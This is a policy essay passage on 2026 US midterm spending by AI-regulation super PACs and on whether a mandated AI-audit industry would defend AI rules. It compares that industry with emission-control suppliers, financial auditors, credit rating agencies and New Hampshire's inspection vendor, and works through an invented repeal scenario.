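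Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal election records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

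Bores lost in June, although Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. But the victory hurt Leading the Future's funding. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count. Ten of the 17 backed by Public First won. Leading the Future did better mostly because it backed many candidates who held safe seats. In its largest gamble of the autumn, the network spent more than $4 million to help the Republican Darline Graham in a South Carolina Senate race, which she lost.

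White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing total came from the crypto industry's attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so that total and Brown's victory are poor evidence about what AI groups can achieve.

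The evidence that Public First influenced a race is better in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law, unseated a Republican congressman. Public First spent $600,000 against the incumbent. A group funded by Chris Larsen, who had paid for most of the solar super PAC's early work, also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary. But Rutinel might have won without either group, because Democrats won many seats that year and two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

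Candidates may not support the policies their backers wanted once they win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million helping Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails for AI. Opponents of regulation still have the easier task, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A group that only wants to prevent regulation can therefore succeed with a minority, as the fossil fuel lobby often has.

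### Who gave, and who did not

Anthropic's money played a smaller part in these campaigns than most people assumed. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections and required it to go towards education and policy work, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Birnbaum's earlier *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* had described the gift as support for candidates.

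Anthropic's Amodei gave Public First $1 million. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had also given more than $880,000 directly to candidates, nearly three times as much as OpenAI employees, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. On the other side, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 cycle, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Those totals include gifts to Republican causes unrelated to AI groups.

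Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, which covers the filings available in April 2026, names no assurance firm as a donor. By then, Public First's super PACs had received money from six individuals, including two Anthropic researchers and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Leading the Future's donors were investors, technology executives and a company linked to the AI search firm Perplexity.

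An assurance firm could be among Public First Action's anonymous donors, who had supplied at least $5.5 million for election spending by April. But it would be surprising if a young company with so little revenue to protect gave secretly on that scale. Most of the non-profits could not give, because American charities like Fathom and METR may not take part in election campaigns. Commercial firms can give, but the only one with AI in its name among the disclosed donors, Perplexity's affiliate, gave its $100,000 to the side that wants lighter rules.

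## Whether the climate mechanism would work for AI

AI audit firms sell to the companies that the rules constrain, as verifiers do in Europe's carbon market, so they are less free to fight those companies than solar firms are to fight coal plants. Older industries that earn their revenue from compliance are therefore a closer comparison for AI assurance than wind and solar. Those industries have usually defended the rules that create demand for their services, but they have often accepted weak versions of those rules and resisted rules on their own conduct.

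### The four premises

An audit mandate can create auditing firms, but probably only a few, because few developers are large enough to need an audit. Under a feed-in tariff, the industry grows as long as the price makes production profitable, but higher profits for auditors do not create more developers to audit. To enlarge the market, legislators would have to require longer audits or extend the duty to the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI. Extending the duty could create a sizable industry, but it would also give thousands of ordinary businesses a reason to oppose the law.

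The firms' stake in the policy would also be small, because they own little that would lose its value. The owner of a solar farm still owes the bank most of the construction cost three years after opening, while an audit firm has staff, methods, some software and an office lease. Suppose an audit firm has $10 million in annual revenue, half of it from legally required audits, and a 20% profit margin. If the law is repealed, the firm loses $5 million a year in revenue, but it can cut most of the costs of those audits within months. Its lasting loss is therefore the profit on them, about $1 million a year.

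Specialised skills could be a kind of fixed asset, but AI developers want the same skills. A model tester whose firm closes can probably find a job at a developer, perhaps for more money. Testers therefore have less to lose from repeal, and some may be reluctant to attack a possible future employer.

By Olson's logic, so few audit firms should find it easy to organise, but each depends on a handful of clients it could lose by campaigning. Suppose a firm audits three developers for $3 million each. A public campaign that raised the mandate's chance of survival by 10 percentage points would protect an expected $900,000 of the firm's yearly revenue. If the campaign also carried a one-in-three chance of losing a client, the expected loss would be $1 million, so the firm would do better to stay quiet. A trade association can avoid this problem, because developers can replace one outspoken auditor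 but cannot boycott the whole profession while the law requires them to hire an auditor.

The remaining premise, that pressure from these firms changes decisions, has the least support. Wind farms and battery plants are spread across hundreds of districts, but much AI testing happens in a few cities such as San Francisco and London, so most legislators would have no testing jobs to protect. Even large investments in Republican districts did not save the wind and solar tax credits in 2025.

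In one respect, though, an audit mandate is safer from repeal than a tax credit. It costs the treasury almost nothing, so a legislature looking for money to pay for tax cuts would gain little by repealing it. The cost also doesn't appear on anyone's electricity bill, so mainly developers would notice it.

### Makers of vehicle emission controls

Suppliers of catalytic converters and exhaust filters show that a firm can sell to an incumbent and still lobby against it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 called for exhaust limits that existing cars could not meet. Firms outside the car industry, led by catalyst makers, developed the core technology of the three-way catalytic converter, which enabled cars to meet those limits. The suppliers' trade association today is the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association (MECA).

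MECA has backed strict rules for years. Its *Comments of the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association* (2022) supported California's plan for tighter car standards, and MECA (2023) supported parts of a federal proposal. Its *Comments of the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association* (2025) said the industry "exists largely because of" regulation of vehicles and fuels.

In May 2026 the EPA proposed to delay limits on soot and smog-forming gases from new cars by two years, to model year 2029 (*Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, called the delay "smart and necessary" and said carmakers could not meet the limits without selling many more electric cars.

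The carmakers' own suppliers contradicted them at a public hearing in June. MECA (2026) testified that the limits did not depend on electric cars, that eight manufacturers had already put particulate filters on more than 96 petrol models for 2026, and that 2027 models were going into production. A delay would therefore help carmakers little and endanger the suppliers' investments. A regulator would struggle to get this information from anyone else who knows the parts as well.

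MECA is a less dependable supporter of rules on greenhouse gases. When the EPA proposed in 2025 to abolish all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, MECA asked it to keep some but accepted looser ones, and agreed that the existing rules had assumed ambitious sales of electric cars. Many of its members sell parts for combustion engines, so they gain more from rules that make those engines cleaner than from rules that replace them. AI auditors might similarly support demanding tests but not a long halt to AI development, which would leave them with less to audit.

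The EPA abolished the greenhouse gas standards anyway in February 2026, as FreightWaves' *Trump EPA ends basis for heavy-duty truck emissions rules* reported. MECA had warned that many of its members could each lose tens of millions of dollars in stranded investments. It had also cited jobs in nearly every state, including Texas, Ohio and both Carolinas. Having jobs in so many states did not save the standards, and AI assurance is unlikely to match that spread for a long time.

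*EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026) reports that in July the EPA proposed changing its rule on nitrogen oxides from trucks but left the numerical limits alone. MECA (2026) welcomed this and accepted keeping today's minimum warranty of 100,000 miles or five years. It is hard to credit the suppliers with saving the limits, because all the major engine makers had already announced trucks that would meet them.

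Job figures from such a lobby also deserve some suspicion. In September 2025 MECA said there were nearly 300,000 North American jobs in clean vehicle technology, including over 70,000 at its own members. In June 2026 it raised the total to nearly 400,000 without explaining the increase.

An exhaust filter works the same way whether or not its maker and the carmaker are on good terms, and anyone can measure what comes out of the exhaust. An audit, however, produces an opinion about the auditor's customer, so a friendly relationship between the two can bias that opinion.

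### Financial auditors before and after 2002

Public companies in the United States have had to hire outside auditors since the 1930s. For most of that time, each company's managers chose the auditor and the company paid. In 2000 Enron, an energy trader, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts.

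Before 2002, the accounting profession used much of its political effort to protect itself. It backed a 1995 law that made it harder for shareholders to sue companies and their auditors. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, planned to stop accounting firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited, but the large firms defeated most of the plan.

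Enron collapsed in December 2001, and an even larger fraud came to light at the telecoms company WorldCom the following June. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also required auditors to check companies' internal financial controls every year, which gave them a lot of new work.

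Small companies soon campaigned against the new audits. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, large companies reported spending an average of about $4.4 million on the first year of compliance. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's lobby, opposed an exemption for small companies. In 2010 Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares held by the public, but kept the requirement for larger ones.

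The same profession fought a rule meant to make auditors more independent. In 2011 the new board asked whether companies should have to change their audit firm every few years. Accounting firms and their clients objected, the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea.

AI auditors would have similar incentives. They would probably side with campaigners for regulation on whether developers must have audits, but they might well side with the developers on how often developers must change auditors and whether auditors may also sell them advice. A large financial audit firm can survive the loss of any one client because thousands of listed companies need audits, and investors want those audits for their own reasons, whereas an AI auditor with three clients would depend more on each of them.

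### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the law requires an opinion and the customer can shop around for it. Agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings, but from the early 1970s the companies issuing the bonds paid instead. In 1975 the SEC began to use approved agencies' ratings in its rules, and other regulators followed, so many investors could hold a bond only if its rating was high enough.

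A rating agency that gave a strict grade to a bundle of mortgages could lose the fee to a more generous rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Besides the fees, mistaken models and a housing bubble contributed to the failure.

Demand for ratings held up while their quality fell. A lobby that profits from a legal duty to obtain ratings, audits or tests will fight for that duty, which can remain in force after it stops being useful.

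### Why a lobby might still help

AI developers and their trade associations already dominate the argument over AI rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied this influence through 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were American, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The researchers asked which policy outcomes would amount to regulatory capture (the bending of rules towards an industry's private interests) and how companies were trying to get them.

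Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned companies withholding or selecting information. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think US policy had already reached that point.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the American audit laws existed. The interviews show how informed people thought influence worked, but cannot measure how much it changed policy. A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found 249 instances of 27 possible mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. That count reflects what journalists choose to cover, and the researchers did not set out to measure how far capture has gone.

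If selective information is a large part of the problem, assurance firms could help as MECA did at the June hearing. A developer may tell legislators that nobody can test for a particular danger, or that a test would delay every product by six months. An auditor that has run the test could correct both claims, if its contracts let it speak.

A lobby with steady revenue might also be more persistent than a campaign group. Public attention to AI will rise and fall with the news, and donors may move on to other causes, but a firm whose revenue depends on a rule has a reason to read every amendment to it. These advantages are modest, but auditors could have them without matching the developers' spending.

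### How it could go wrong

An auditor gets the same fee whether its work prevents a disaster or only produces paperwork. If the easiest audits to sell consist mainly of checking documents, the audit lobby will defend that kind of audit, and legislators may believe they have dealt with the danger. This would be worse than wasting money, because a clean audit report could make it harder to pass a law that requires testing the models themselves.

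Weak tests could also stay in the law. Suppose a firm spends $5 million developing a test and training its staff to run it, and the state adopts that test as its standard. If researchers later show that models can pass the test and still be dangerous, the firm has a financial incentive to argue that the test needs only a small revision. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting an agency update the tests and by giving each standard an expiry date, although the auditors would still lobby the agency.

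Rules with high fixed costs can favour the largest developers. A $3 million audit is 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.006% for one earning $50 billion. Only three of the interviews in the study by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI rules to hold back competitors. One economist thought the worry did not apply when training a single model costs a billion dollars. That answer is convincing if the rules cover only the largest developers, but much less so if auditors get them extended to small companies. A revenue threshold deals with the problem, but auditors have a financial reason to want it set low.

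Auditors may also lose their independence without anybody bribing them. One interviewee noted that auditors and developers attend the same conferences on AI policy and standards. Auditors who hope for repeat business, or for a job with the client, may come to see problems the way the client does.

### Public money, assigned auditors, liability and public testing

Wei and colleagues suggest independent funding for auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend funding outside audits and government AI institutes with a mix of public money and industry fees. A legislature could, for example, charge every large developer a levy and let the regulator pay the auditors from it. The developer would still bear much of the cost but could not withhold the fee from a critical auditor. However, auditors would then depend on the regulator's budget, and could face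 pressure if the government wants good news about a national AI industry.

The regulator could also assign auditors to developers. Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment that Stein and colleagues cite on auditor independence. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

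Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied under the new system, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of assignment. It is also far easier to measure smoke than to tell whether an AI model is dangerous.

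A rule that assigns auditors may be hard to pass. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The agencies opposed the plan, the final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice. An AI audit lobby might oppose a similar proposal, which is a reason to put assignment into the original law, before there are many auditors to object.

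If auditors had to pay for harm that a competent audit would have prevented, they would have a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer leniency. But a firm with $10 million in revenue cannot pay a billion-dollar judgment, and the fear of one may drive it out of the market. In July 2010 a new law exposed rating agencies to more liability for ratings printed in bond offerings. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings, sales of some bonds stalled, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would make liability workable for small auditors, but it would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

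The most far-reaching remedy is for government bodies to do some of the testing. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to decide where this makes sense. Eight were American, in areas such as aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and the accounts of listed companies. The ninth was the EU's regime for auditing large online platforms. For each regime, they estimated how severe and uncertain the risks were, how costly it was to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information was, and how concentrated the market was. They compared these estimates with how much of the auditing a public body did.

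Public bodies did more of the checking where the dangers were greater and the market more concentrated. They are heavily involved in certifying aircraft, while private firms check most radio devices under government supervision. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in tests for critical dangers when those tests require access to a model's internal workings or reveal sensitive information, such as how to misuse the model for a cyberattack. Private firms under public oversight could audit developers' management and most of their security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

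The study estimates that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. It shows who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. Its recommendations assume that an arrangement suited to an industry's risks will tend to be effective. It also covers only nine cases, and history and politics influenced who audits in each one.

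If governments followed this advice, private auditors would lose some of the most important work and, with it, part of their reason to lobby. Public testers do not depend on clients, which helps protect the quality of the most critical tests, but their agency cannot fund a campaign when a new government wants to close it. The country would also be less able to count on private firms to defend those tests.

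### Other firms with something to gain

Cybersecurity companies have the money and Washington offices that AI auditors lack, and the largest earn billions of dollars a year. A law requiring AI developers to guard their models against theft would bring these companies business. However, AI developers would be a small share of their customers, just as wind farms are a small part of the big insurers' business, and many cybersecurity companies build their own products on the developers' models.

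Makers of verification hardware could have a stake much closer to that of a turbine maker. Such hardware would let a regulator or a foreign government check where AI chips are or how much computing a data centre has done. A company that built a factory for these devices would provide local jobs and own a plant with few other uses. So far this industry hardly exists. Chipmakers are best placed to build the checks into chips, but Nvidia, the largest, argued publicly in 2025 against compulsory kill switches and back doors.

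Developers that would benefit from strict rules are the most likely source of substantial funding. Honeywell and Chemours supported limits on old refrigerants because they had patented the replacements. A developer that already pays for extensive testing might likewise want every rival to do the same. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

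These allies are useful until the rule requires more than they already do. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public support it much less in private. A company may also stop supporting regulation when it falls behind and needs to release its next model quickly.

### A repeal fight in the third year

In this invented example, a state requires large AI developers to have a yearly audit. Three years after the requirement takes effect, a legislator introduces a bill to repeal it. The following figures are all assumptions.

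- Eight developers each pay $3 million a year for the audit and lose another $7 million in staff time and delayed releases.
- Four specialist firms share six of the audits, which bring in 60% of their revenue. One global accounting firm does the other two.
- Auditors keep 20% of their fees as profit.
- No disaster has occurred, and the audits have found some problems that the developers then fixed.

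| Who | What repeal would change | Likely testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist auditors | Each loses $4.5 million of its $7.5 million in revenue | For keeping the audit, mostly through an association |
| Accounting firm | Loses $6 million, a tiny part of its revenue | Probably none, since it also sells developers advice |
| Developers | Together save $80 million a year | For repeal, mostly through trade associations, though one or two may defend the law |
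| Non-profit evaluators | Lose no revenue, but perhaps some influence | For keeping it, with more credibility than the auditors |
| AI insurers | Lose reports that help them set prices | For keeping it, if they have come to rely on the reports |
| Residents | Face a slightly higher risk that nobody can measure | Almost none, apart from campaign groups |

The auditors would lose $4.8 million a year in profit, while the developers would gain $80 million. If a united side's chance of winning equals its share of the total stakes, as in the simple contest used earlier for the solar subsidy, the mandate would have a 6% chance of surviving. If the auditors fought as though their whole $24 million in revenue were at stake, the chance would be 23%.

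Now suppose two of the eight developers would each gain $15 million a year, after their own costs, from keeping rivals under the same duty. The stakes in favour of the mandate rise to $34.8 million and those against it fall to $60 million, which gives a 37% chance. As with the utility that built wind farms, two large developers that switched sides would matter more than the whole profession the policy had created. The model leaves out public opinion and the inertia that protects existing laws, both of which could improve the odds considerably.

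New Hampshire recently had a fight of this kind over car inspections. Republican legislators voted in 2025 to end the yearly safety and emissions checks, arguing that the checks were a financial burden and did not keep roads safe. Gordon-Darby, which had the exclusive contract to run the testing programme, expected to lose at least $4.1 million in fees in 2026 and to close its operations in the state, according to NH Journal's *Judge throws wrench in inspection repeal, NHGOP hits the gas*. The state's car dealers also opposed the repeal, according to the local public radio station (NHPR, 2026).

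After defenders of the inspections failed to stop the repeal in the legislature, Gordon-Darby sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge barred the state from ending the programme (NHPR, *New Hampshire car inspections here to stay*, 2026). Inspections stopped anyway because the state had refused to renew its only vendor's contract (Insurance Journal, *US Judge Again Refuses to Allow New Hampshire to Abolish Auto Inspections*, 2026). On 30 April an appeals court suspended the judge's order, saying she had probably been wrong to find that Gordon-Darby had a valid claim (NHPR, 2026).

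Gordon-Darby could argue that the repeal broke the federal Clean Air Act. Auditors in the invented state would have no federal AI law to rely on unless Congress had passed one. There would be more than one firm defending the mandate, but few members of the public would have a reason to defend a rule that applies to only eight companies.

The auditors would probably look for a compromise before the vote, as MECA did on greenhouse gases. An audit every two years would halve their income from the law but keep audits mandatory, and the developers might accept it to avoid a public fight. Letting developers assess themselves would save them more, but the auditors would have the most reason to refuse that offer.
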